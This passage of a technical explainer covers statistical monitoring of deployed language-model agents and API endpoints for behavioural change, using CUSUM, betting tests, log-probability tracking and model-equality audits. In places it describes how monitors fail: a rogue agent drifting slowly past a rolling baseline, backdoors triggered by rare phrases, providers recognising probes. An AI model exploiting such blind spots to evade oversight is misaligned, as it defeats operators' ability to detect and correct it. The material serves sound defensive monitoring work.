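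The basic remedy is to pin the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and to have it rescore a fixed set of human-labelled runs at regular intervals. Changes to the agent cannot affect those old runs, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge has changed. The shop needs at least 300 acceptable runs in the set to notice a fall in specificity from 0.97 to 0.95, which would raise the number of false alarms in 300 runs from about nine to about 15.

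Li tested a version of this method that mixes the labelled examples into the stream of live ones. When Li silently replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 trials. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 trials. Li ran these tests on chat answers and then on summaries, but not on long agent traces. If the judge and agent alarms go off at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the agent alarm unreliable. A real fault in the agent that began in the same week would therefore go undetected until the operator rescored recent runs with a trusted judge.

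*PromptOps* (2026) describes how a frozen judge can still come to agree less with people because the cases have changed. A judge whose labelled set consists of cracked kettles and late parcels may do badly when the shop starts to sell furniture and customers complain about missing screws, even though its scores on the old set stay steady. The shop therefore also needs people to label some recent runs every month. It should keep these separate from the fixed set so that it can tell a change in the judge from a change in what customers ask.

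## Deciding statistically that behaviour has changed

Suppose the agent refunded 63% of damage complaints in last week's scored runs, when the approved rate is 60%. The shop handles about 920 damage complaints a week, and at that volume chance alone moves the rate by three points or more in about one week out of 16, so the figure is weak evidence that the agent has changed. The shop can wait for more runs, but it also has to choose what to compare them with and how much evidence should set off an alarm.

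### Choosing a baseline

A fixed baseline is a set of rates from a period that staff reviewed and accepted. Because it never moves, even slow drift eventually shows up against it. But it also causes alarms when customers bring different complaints. In the month when the courier got careless, a fixed baseline for the overall refund rate would have set off an alarm, because the rate rose from 30% to 45% even though the agent handled each kind of complaint as before.

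A rolling baseline consists of recent runs, such as last month's. It adapts to new customers and seasons, but it also adapts to slow drift. Say the refund rate for damaged goods climbs by two points a month, from 60% to 90% in 15 months. If the shop compares each month with the one before and acts on a difference of more than five points, it will probably never act. With a fixed baseline, the same rule would lead it to act in about the third month.

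In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) produced both failures in a simulation of agents that learn from one another. The fixed baseline caused repeated alarms as the agents picked up legitimate new information. The rolling baseline avoided those alarms but largely missed a rogue agent that changed its answers gradually. Under simplified assumptions, they also prove that a rolling baseline can reveal a sudden, lasting change only until the changed runs fill the window. A team that compares each week with the previous four therefore has about four weeks to notice a jump before the baseline consists entirely of the new behaviour.

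To separate a change in requests from a change in the agent, the shop can compare like with like. It measures the refund rate for each kind of complaint and, if it wants a single number, weights the current rates by the old mix of complaints:

standardised rate = Σₓ P_old(x) · P_now(a | x)

Here P_old(x) is the share of complaints of type x in the baseline period, and P_now(a | x) is how often the agent now takes action a on that type. The standardised rate stays at 30% in the month of the careless courier but rises to 42% in the month when the agent began to refund 90% of damage complaints.

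Matching by type is usually the best choice, but the result depends heavily on the categories. If most damage used to be scratches and is now shattered glass, a higher refund rate within "damaged goods" may be correct. A new type of complaint has no baseline. The agent shouldn't sort the complaints itself, because a changed agent may also sort them differently. If customers learn that the agent is generous, more of them may report damage. The standardised rate leaves out this change in the mix of complaints, even though the agent caused it, so the shop should track the mix as well.

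*WATCH* (2025), a system for monitoring deployed models, partly automates this diagnosis by running two monitors in parallel, one of which tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the system attributes the problem to an extreme change in the inputs. If only the other monitor does, the system attributes the problem to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. This rule could mislead the shop if the courier got careless in the same month as a bad prompt edit, because both monitors would raise an alarm and the shop might investigate only the courier.

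### Why repeated tests mislead

Testing many measures produces more false alarms, just as checking many slices of traffic does. If the shop tests 20 measures every day at the 5% level, it gets 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a day on average even if the agent never changes, and staff will soon stop reading the alarms.

The shop could use a stricter significance level. Twenty daily tests make 7,300 tests a year, so to get only one false alarm a year, it would have to run each test at about the 0.014% level. It would then need nearly three times as many runs to detect the same change, by the usual sample-size formula.

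Testing the same data again as it grows makes false alarms more likely, because each test is another opportunity for a "significant" result to appear by chance. Li repeated a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after every new observation, which the paper calls the industry's default method of monitoring a model judge. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In 60 streams with a real change, 16 of its apparent detections came before the change.

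The inflation in false alarms isn't always so visible. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, repeated a standard two-sample test on growing batches of answers from three unchanged models. The standard test gave false alarms in 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% of trials, against 4.2%, 0% and 0% for their own method. With 24 trials per model, that is four false alarms against one, a difference that could easily be luck. Li's result is much stronger evidence, partly because the test in that study ran after every observation rather than after every batch.

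Separate daily tests also waste evidence, because each one ignores the data from earlier days. A small rise may be too weak to stand out on any single day but obvious over two weeks.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM (cumulative sum) accumulates evidence across runs. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control, and Wang and Xie (2022) give a modern derivation in *Sequential change-point detection*.

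Let x_t be what the agent did in run t. The operator specifies how likely each result is under the baseline, p₀, and under the change it wants to detect, p₁. If the change began at run k, the evidence for it by run t is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios since then:

log[p₁(x_k)/p₀(x_k)] + … + log[p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)]

Nobody knows k, so CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, and counts "no change yet" as zero. This sounds like a lot of computation, but every possible starting point gains the same new term when a run arrives. The best one therefore stays the best unless its total falls below zero, in which case it is better to start again. The whole calculation reduces to

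S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log[p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)]),

with an alarm when S_t passes a threshold. The software has to remember only one number.

Suppose the refund agent has a tool that displays a customer's full payment history. It normally uses this tool in 2% of runs, and the shop wants to know quickly if that share doubles to 4%. Each run that uses the tool adds log(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the sum, and each run that doesn't adds log(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206. Before the change, the average step is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0206 = −0.0063, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average step is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079, so the sum climbs.

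With a threshold of 10, the average delay is about 10/0.0079 ≈ 1,260 runs, or roughly four days of the shop's traffic. Wang and Xie also prove that false alarms are on average more than e^threshold runs apart, which is about 22,000 runs here. Both figures assume that the runs are independent.

The minimum of 22,000 runs is very loose. The proof allows for every attempt to climb from zero ending after one run, while real attempts often last longer and usually fail. A fuller approximation from the same derivation gives about 4.4 million runs in this example, which the shop would take 37 years to reach, so it can use a lower threshold.

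| Threshold | Approximate delay | Guaranteed average gap between false alarms | Estimated average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 runs | 55 runs | 10,000 runs |
| 6 | 760 runs | 400 runs | 80,000 runs |
| 8 | 1,010 runs | 3,000 runs | 600,000 runs |
| 10 | 1,260 runs | 22,000 runs | 4.4 million runs |

Raising the threshold by two adds about 250 runs to the delay and makes false alarms more than seven times rarer. This is a good trade-off, and no method can improve on it much. When false alarms are rare, the shortest delay any method can achieve grows with the logarithm of the gap between false alarms, and CUSUM achieves that delay if p₀ and p₁ are correct.

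The assumed new rate will rarely be exactly right, because nobody knows in advance how an agent will change. If use of the payment-history tool jumps to 8% instead of 4%, the same CUSUM with a threshold of 10 still works well and takes about 270 runs to raise an alarm. If use rises only to 2.5%, the average step stays negative, so an alarm would typically take tens of thousands of runs. A fall in use doesn't raise the sum, so a shop that worries about an agent neglecting a tool has to run a second CUSUM in the other direction. Wang and Xie describe ways to handle an unknown change, such as running several CUSUMs at once or estimating the new rate from recent data, but these require more computation or take longer to detect a change.

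### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A newer family of tests measures evidence as the winnings of a hypothetical sceptic, who starts with $1 and bets on each run that the agent no longer follows its baseline. The bets must be fair or unfavourable to the sceptic if the baseline still holds, so the sceptic can't expect to profit unless the agent's behaviour has changed.

The CUSUM example already contains such a bet. The sceptic's money doubles when the agent uses the payment-history tool and is multiplied by 0.96/0.98 when it doesn't. At the baseline rate, the average factor is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. Statisticians call a factor like this an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The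 shop can therefore check the wealth after every run for years and stop whenever it likes, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Tracking several measures only requires a higher target. Li runs a separate bet for each combination of scoring criterion and topic, and divides the permitted error among them. With 20 measures, the target for each bet rises from $20 to $400, and the chance of any false alarm over the system's life stays below 5%. Daily tests on the same 20 measures would average one false alarm a day. In the payment-history example, the higher target raises the delay from about 380 runs to about 760.

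These figures apply if the change has already happened when the betting starts. The sceptic keeps losing money while the agent is unchanged. After 10,000 unchanged runs, almost nothing is left of the dollar, and winning it back would take about 8,000 changed runs. A simple betting test is therefore best for a question with a clear starting point, such as whether yesterday's release changed the agent.

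*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) handles open-ended monitoring by starting a new bet at every step and combining the bets, so that one always starts when the change does. CUSUM works in much the same way, since resetting its sum to zero amounts to topping the sceptic's wealth up to $1. Because of these top-ups, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee is now about the average time between false alarms. Shin and colleagues prove it without assuming that the observations are independent or follow a known distribution. They tested the method on a basketball team's results, defining the baseline as losing by at least one point on average and the change as winning by more than one. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

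The stronger guarantee makes detection slower. To guarantee an average of 120,000 runs between false alarms, a year of the shop's traffic, the threshold has to be log(120,000) = 11.7, and detecting a change then takes about 1,470 runs. If the shop trusts the estimate based on independent runs, a threshold of about 6.4 gives the same average gap and detects the change in about 810 runs.

### An audit of two models

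Richter and colleagues used betting to test whether a model still behaves like an approved version. An auditor sends each prompt to both models, and a scoring function rates the two answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network then bets on how the scores differ:

W_t = W_(t−1) × [1 + φ(b_t) − φ(b′_t)] / e^ε

W_t is the wealth after prompt t, starting from 1, and b_t and b′_t are the scores of the old and the current model. φ is the network, trained only on earlier prompts, so each bet is set before the result is known. If the models behave alike, φ has the same average for both and the wealth doesn't tend to grow. Dividing by e^ε reduces the wealth at every bet, so only differences larger than the tolerance ε can make it grow in the long run. The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% error rate.

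A network can learn to exploit any difference between the two sets of scores, not just a difference in their averages. This matters for safety because two models can be equally toxic on average while only one occasionally produces something appalling.

The researchers fine-tuned away the safety training of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, saving ten versions of each along the way. With ε = 0, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of trials. Versions that had changed more took fewer prompts to detect. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

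They also tuned Llama 3 on harmless tasks to see whether its toxicity would change. All five tuned versions became more toxic, and at strict tolerances the test detected every one in every trial. The most toxic version was tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An operator who approved that tuning for its effect on code would have had no reason to expect an increase in toxicity.

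The experiments are good evidence that the method works on single answers from small models. An agent's runs are longer and more varied, so the number of runs needed could be quite different. The auditor also needs a score that captures the behaviour and access to both models, which becomes difficult once the provider has retired the old one. Noise in the scores slows the test down but doesn't stop it from working. Richter and colleagues warn that the method isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers.

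### Monitoring one output as it unfolds

Some monitors use similar statistics for a different purpose. They follow a single answer or run as the model produces it and try to stop it before it goes wrong. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a very simple monitor of this kind. A separate model scores the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator collects outputs that people or software have labelled safe or unsafe, and picks the highest value that keeps false alarms on the safe ones within a chosen limit.

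They compared this simple threshold with two versions of *E-valuator* (2025), which runs a sequential betting test on the same step-by-step scores. On maths problems, the threshold stopped wrong solutions about halfway through. *E-valuator* caught more of them but much later, and one version exceeded its false-alarm limit on the weaker of two models. The quality of the scores mattered more than the statistical method. With a false-alarm limit of around 30%, monitors using a specialised scoring model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while those using the answering model's own word probabilities caught about half. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the successful attempts.

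*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to find the point where a model starts hallucinating. In theory, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could flag the change after about 1.3 tokens. The best detector in the study took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught, and a simpler one took 31.

A monitor of this kind might stop the refund agent before the second $80 payment. It can't show that the agent now refunds 90% of damage complaints, because each of those refunds looks acceptable on its own. Its error rate is also different because it applies to every output, so at 10,000 runs a month, a 5% limit could interrupt about 500 acceptable runs. The limit holds only if the labelled examples resemble live traffic, and new products or customers can make them outdated. The shop therefore still needs to test the whole stream to check that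 the monitor's threshold remains right.

### Where agents break the assumptions

The figures for CUSUM come from independent runs, but Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that real interactions with language models are far from independent. Users react to earlier answers, tools return new information, and each result can influence the next request. Xie recommends measuring the whole interaction rather than each prompt and response. For an agent, this means that 40 tool calls in one run count as one observation.

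**Repeat users** can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the agent still uses the payment-history tool in 2% of runs, but the uses come in pairs because the same customer writes again straight away. Each pair adds 1.386 to the CUSUM at once. With a threshold of 10, the estimated gap between false alarms drops from 4.4 million runs to about 58,000. If the uses come in threes, it drops to about 15,000, which is less than the "guaranteed" 22,000. The shop can avoid most of these extra false alarms by counting each customer once a day.

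Betting tests don't require runs to be independent, but each bet must still be fair given everything that has happened so far. If a customer has just triggered the tool, the chance that the next run will use it is well above 2%, so a sceptic who bets at the usual odds has an unfair advantage.

**Delayed outcomes** make recent behaviour look too good. If customers take up to two weeks to report a missing refund, yesterday's runs will seem almost faultless. The shop should judge every run at the same age, for example after 14 days, although this adds 14 days to the detection delay. In the meantime, it can watch signals that arrive sooner, such as tool use.

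**Several changes at once** are hard to separate and can hide one another. If a new prompt lowers the refund rate by five points while stored memories raise it by five, no test on the refund rate will detect either change. Other measures may still move, so it helps to track more than one. After an alarm, the last run at which the CUSUM was zero is a natural estimate of when the change began. The shop can compare that date with its change log, although this won't help much if it released three changes on the same day.

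Agents that learn are the hardest case because their memory is meant to change some of their behaviour. Helm and colleagues show that CUSUM with a rolling baseline still misses drift that is slow enough, while CUSUM with a fixed baseline accumulates changes from legitimate learning until it raises a false alarm. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all genuine learning and catch every adversary who shifts behaviour slowly.

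The shop could run a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow ones. It would replace the fixed baseline only after somebody had read a sample of runs and judged the new behaviour acceptable, which the statistics can't determine. A careless reviewer might still approve drift in small steps, so it is worth also keeping the launch baseline and comparing current behaviour against it once or twice a year.

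### How large a change matters

With enough data, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter. A provider with 10 million runs a month can reliably tell a 2.02% rate of tool use from a 2.00% one, but that difference hardly justifies paging an engineer. Operators therefore need to set a tolerated difference and take no action when behaviour changes by less than that amount.

The easiest way to set a tolerance is in money. Say each refund costs the shop $30 more than the replacement or voucher it could have offered. With 4,000 damage complaints a month, every extra percentage point of refunds costs $1,200. An owner willing to lose up to $6,000 a month before anyone investigates should tolerate a rise of five points, from 60% to 65%.

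The test then has to compare the data with 65%, not 60%. Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise to 70%. A CUSUM that compares 70% with 60% gains 0.0216 per damage complaint after such a rise and, with a threshold of 10, takes about 460 complaints. One that compares 70% with 65% gains only 0.0056 and takes about 1,780, or 13 days instead of three or four. A better algorithm can't remove this extra delay, because Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that the shortest possible delay depends on how far the new behaviour is from the nearest acceptable behaviour. The CUSUM with the five-point tolerance would still detect a large change quickly. If the agent began to refund 90% of damage complaints, it would take only about 200 complaints.

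Many behaviours cannot be given a monetary value. For these, an operator can set the tolerance by measuring how much the agent's behaviour varies under changes the operator already accepts. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues used the difference between Llama 3 with its normal settings and the same model with different sampling settings. For translation, they used the difference between simple prompts and prompts with worked examples. With the translation tolerance, the test distinguished a specialised translation model from Llama 3 in nearly every trial after 100 samples.

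With larger models, the same method produced a tolerance more than eight times as wide, because adding examples to the prompt improved the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 so much. In ten trials with up to 600 samples each, the test then found no difference between this model with simple prompts and a specialised translation model half its size, although the translation model's average quality score was about 55% higher. This was correct by the researchers' definition, because the gap was no bigger than the one that better prompting produced. But a tolerance wide enough to include a 55% improvement might also include a serious decline, so an operator should express the tolerance in familiar terms before adopting it.

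Each measure needs its own limit. Li allows scores to fall by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly to absorb noise in the baseline. The same allowance would be too large for the payment-history tool, because its use could rise from 2% to 7% without triggering an alarm.

No tolerance is acceptable for the worst failures, but a test on rates is too slow to help with them. If double payments rose from one to two in 10,000 runs, a CUSUM with a threshold of 10 would need about 260,000 runs to detect the increase. That is more than two years at the shop's volume, so the shop has to look for each double payment individually.

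## Sending fixed probes to detect a changed model or agent

Figures from live traffic depend partly on what customers ask for, so the shop has to compare complaints of the same type. It can avoid this problem by sending the same input, called a probe, to its agent or the model behind it at regular intervals. Because the probe stays the same, any lasting change in the answers must come from the agent, its model or its tools.

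The shop also decides how many probes to send, so a quiet week doesn't delay detection. Many probes don't need a right answer, because the shop only checks whether the distribution of answers has changed. The main drawback is narrow coverage, since a probe about a cracked kettle shows little about how the agent handles gifts.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing one old answer with one new one would cause constant false alarms, because a model's answers to identical requests vary even when nobody has changed anything. Part of this variation is deliberate. The model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the server converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random:

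P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which customers can often set. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at 0 the server always picks that token.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and batch size can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Each addition involves a little rounding, so a different order can slightly change the scores the model uses to choose each word. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who identify varying server load, which changes the batch size, as the main cause. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, and all the outputs matched once the calculations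 no longer depended on batch size.

Small differences grow during an agent's run because one different word early on can lead to a different tool call. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Runs of the same task diverged within the first few percent of their text. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios in every run, failed one in every run, and had varying results on the other 16. An evaluator therefore has to send each probe many times and compare two distributions of answers.

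### Tracking log probabilities

Along with the chosen token, some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These are much more informative than the token alone. Suppose the probability of "Hello" drops from 60% to 55%. An evaluator who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 1,500 answers from before the change and 1,500 from after it to detect the drop reliably. An evaluator who has the log probabilities can see the drop almost directly, apart from noise caused by batching and hardware.

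Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap monitor on this idea. They send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" to an endpoint (an address at which a provider serves a model) and request one token of output. After collecting N answers from each of two periods, they average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one answer's list, they use the lowest value on that list, because the true value can't be higher. The difference between the periods is

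S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

where n is the number of different tokens and āᵢ is the average log probability of token i.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 before, and −0.62, −1.38 and −2.50 after. Then S = (0.12 + 0.22 + 0.20)/3 = 0.18. The researchers use a permutation test to find out whether chance alone could produce this difference. They pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups of the original size, and calculate S again. If three of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.18 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the endpoint has probably changed.

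A prompt as short as the letter "x" can reveal a change in how a model handles refunds, because most modifications, such as further training or storing the weights at lower precision, alter weights throughout the model and so shift its answers to almost everything. Longer prompts hardly helped. AUROC (here, the chance that the test ranks a changed model above an unchanged one) differed by about one percentage point between the shortest prompt tested and the longest, which had 33 tokens.

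To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions further on 1 to 512 conversations, and deleted weights or added random noise in others.

| Method | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
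| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of tracking is its lower cost. But tracking did better on the smallest changes, reliably detecting the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of training that uses fewer resources and makes much smaller changes to a model. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step did.

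The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The benchmark compared two sets of ten answers, so at that rate the monitor takes ten hours to collect enough new answers for one test.

### What log probabilities revealed in the field

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They couldn't confirm when an endpoint had really changed, so they chose a strict alarm rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 answers with the previous 24, and they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical listed token had changed by a factor of about 2.7.

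The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Ordinary noise is unlikely to explain many of them, but the rule would miss most of the subtle changes in TinyChange. Like any rule with a rolling baseline, it would also miss slow drift, because it compares each day with the day before.

No provider confirmed any of these changes. When the researchers asked some of them about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 are therefore unexplained shifts in output, and at least one may be trivial. On one endpoint the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

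Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The fact that most of the endpoints served such models explains only part of this result. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined observation, compared with 34 in 31.5 years for the other seven providers. The published weights of an open model don't change, but each provider runs them on its own hardware and software and may compress them to save money. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause.

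This method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, but not when they used OpenAI's own service.

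### Inputs on which two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the output text. It relies on prompts for which the model's two highest-scoring candidates for the first output token have almost the same score.

Suppose the top two tokens have exactly equal scores, so the server picks each one half the time. A tiny change to the model then raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of that token goes from 50% to 1/(1 + e^(−0.01)) = 50.25%, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it goes from 50% to 1/(1 + e^(−10)) = 99.995%. If one token had instead led by 5 points, the server would have picked it practically every time at the low temperature, both before and after the change. At low temperatures, prompts are therefore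 extremely sensitive to small model changes if their top two tokens are nearly tied, and almost useless for detecting them otherwise.

Two tokens should almost never tie exactly, but computers store scores with limited precision, and noise from batching can push either of two close tokens into first place. B3IT finds near-ties by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested. B3IT then samples each chosen prompt 50 times to get a baseline.

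Raising an alarm whenever a baseline token no longer appears can cause frequent false alarms if each check collects only a few answers. With two equally likely tokens, three new answers will all be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, even though nothing has changed. An hourly check on one such prompt would average six false alarms a day. Collecting ten answers per check cuts the probability to 0.2% but costs more than three times as much.

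Using several prompts is more efficient. For each prompt, the researchers calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. In the two-token case, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, while a two-to-one split gives 0.17. If the model hasn't changed, the average distance is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.17 = 0.25. If every tie has broken, the average is 0.5. With five prompts, an unchanged model reaches an average of 0.5 only when all five give three identical answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, about one in 1,000. This assumes the answers are independent. Requests sent at the same moment may share a batch, so spacing them out is probably safer.

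With five prompts and three answers to each, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost. Log-probability tracking costs $0.14 a year, but it sends one request an hour where B3IT sends 15, so the two cost about the same per request.

The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One of them changed because the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion on 29 January 2026, according to its public changelog. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have used the new model under the old name without knowing it. Two of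 the other seven changes may relate to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model, but the researchers could not confirm this.

B3IT has trouble with models that reason before they answer. The monitor can use the first word of the reasoning if the provider returns it, but the method failed completely on two endpoints that hid the reasoning. Near-ties are also specific to each model, so the operator has to search for new ones after a change.

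*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids that search by using the same ordinary prompts for every model. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests at each check, converts the answers into vectors and compares their distribution with the baseline. It combines the evidence over time using e-values. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower-precision weights at the first check after the change. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect.

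In December 2025 the monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Because the cause was confirmed, this is better evidence than the unexplained shifts found with log probabilities, though it is only one case. In November 2025, one provider's version of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at nearly every check, while the developer's own endpoint triggered none. An operator can't learn much from alarms on an endpoint that unstable.

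### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

An endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start will look stable. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) therefore separates two questions: which model an endpoint serves, and whether its configuration has changed since the last evaluation. To answer the first question, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to compare with the endpoint.

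Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from an endpoint with answers from a reference, usually the published weights running on the auditor's own computer. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token. The distance between the two sources is

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

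If the same model produced both sets of answers, the answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and the distance is about zero. A permutation test shows whether a larger distance could be due to chance.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected lower-precision weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

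Later results are less favourable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detects lower-precision versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It also reports that two honest providers can fail the test just because they use different serving software. *KBF* (2026) is designed to reduce such false alarms by asking questions at the limits of a model's knowledge, because changes in deployment alter those answers much less often.

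*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper test for customers of relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could secretly substitute a cheaper one. The test asks the model five questions, each requiring a choice from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in which answers they give most often when choosing "at random", so the shares of each answer work as a fingerprint. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each question from an official endpoint once, and then 50 from the relay at each audit. The auditor then compares the shares for each question with a chi-squared test and combines the five results using a formula that gives most weight to the strongest evidence.

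The researchers tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they examined most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. But complete substitutions are easy to detect. Model Equality Testing also caught nearly all of them in its own experiments, except for swaps between related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

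A relay can also fail the new test without replacing the model. Miao and colleagues tried 26 configuration changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a different temperature. Under the minor changes, Claude passed at least 69% of the time, but the other three models often failed. When the relay requested a particular answer style or format, DeepSeek passed at most 1% of the time. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to ask the relay's operator what has changed.

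| Method | Compares the endpoint with | What the auditor needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Its own past | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Few endpoints return them |
| B3IT | Its own past | The first token of output | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | Fails if the provider hides the reasoning |
| Model Equality Testing | A trusted copy or its own past | 200 to 250 answers from each source | Less than $1 per audit | Misses some lower-precision models |
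| Relay audit | A trusted copy | 250 short answers, plus 5,000 stored ones | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Harmless settings can trigger it |

A dishonest provider could recognise any of these probes and send it to the right model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make probes harder to recognise in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by using ordinary user requests, each sent only once. They rank the endpoint's answer among many answers from a reference model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The auditor has to run the reference model locally, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT-6.

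A company that buys access to a closed model directly from its developer has no independent copy, so it can only compare the endpoint's current responses with earlier ones. If it buys access to the same model through a reseller, it can use the developer's endpoint as the reference.

### Running scheduled tasks through the whole agent

Probes sent straight to a model bypass the harness, so they would have missed all three of Anthropic's harmful changes to Claude Code. To catch changes like these, an operator has to send probes through the whole agent.

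The shop could create a test customer with a few past orders and connect the agent to a copy of the payment system, so that refunds move no real money. Every night a script would send the same complaints and record the tool calls, the refund amounts and the final state of the ledger. The script should use the exact public build that customers use. It should also use the same interface, because an unrelated display change helped hide Claude Code's session bug from Anthropic's engineers. In one task, the test customer should wait more than an hour before replying, so that the test can catch bugs in resumed sessions.

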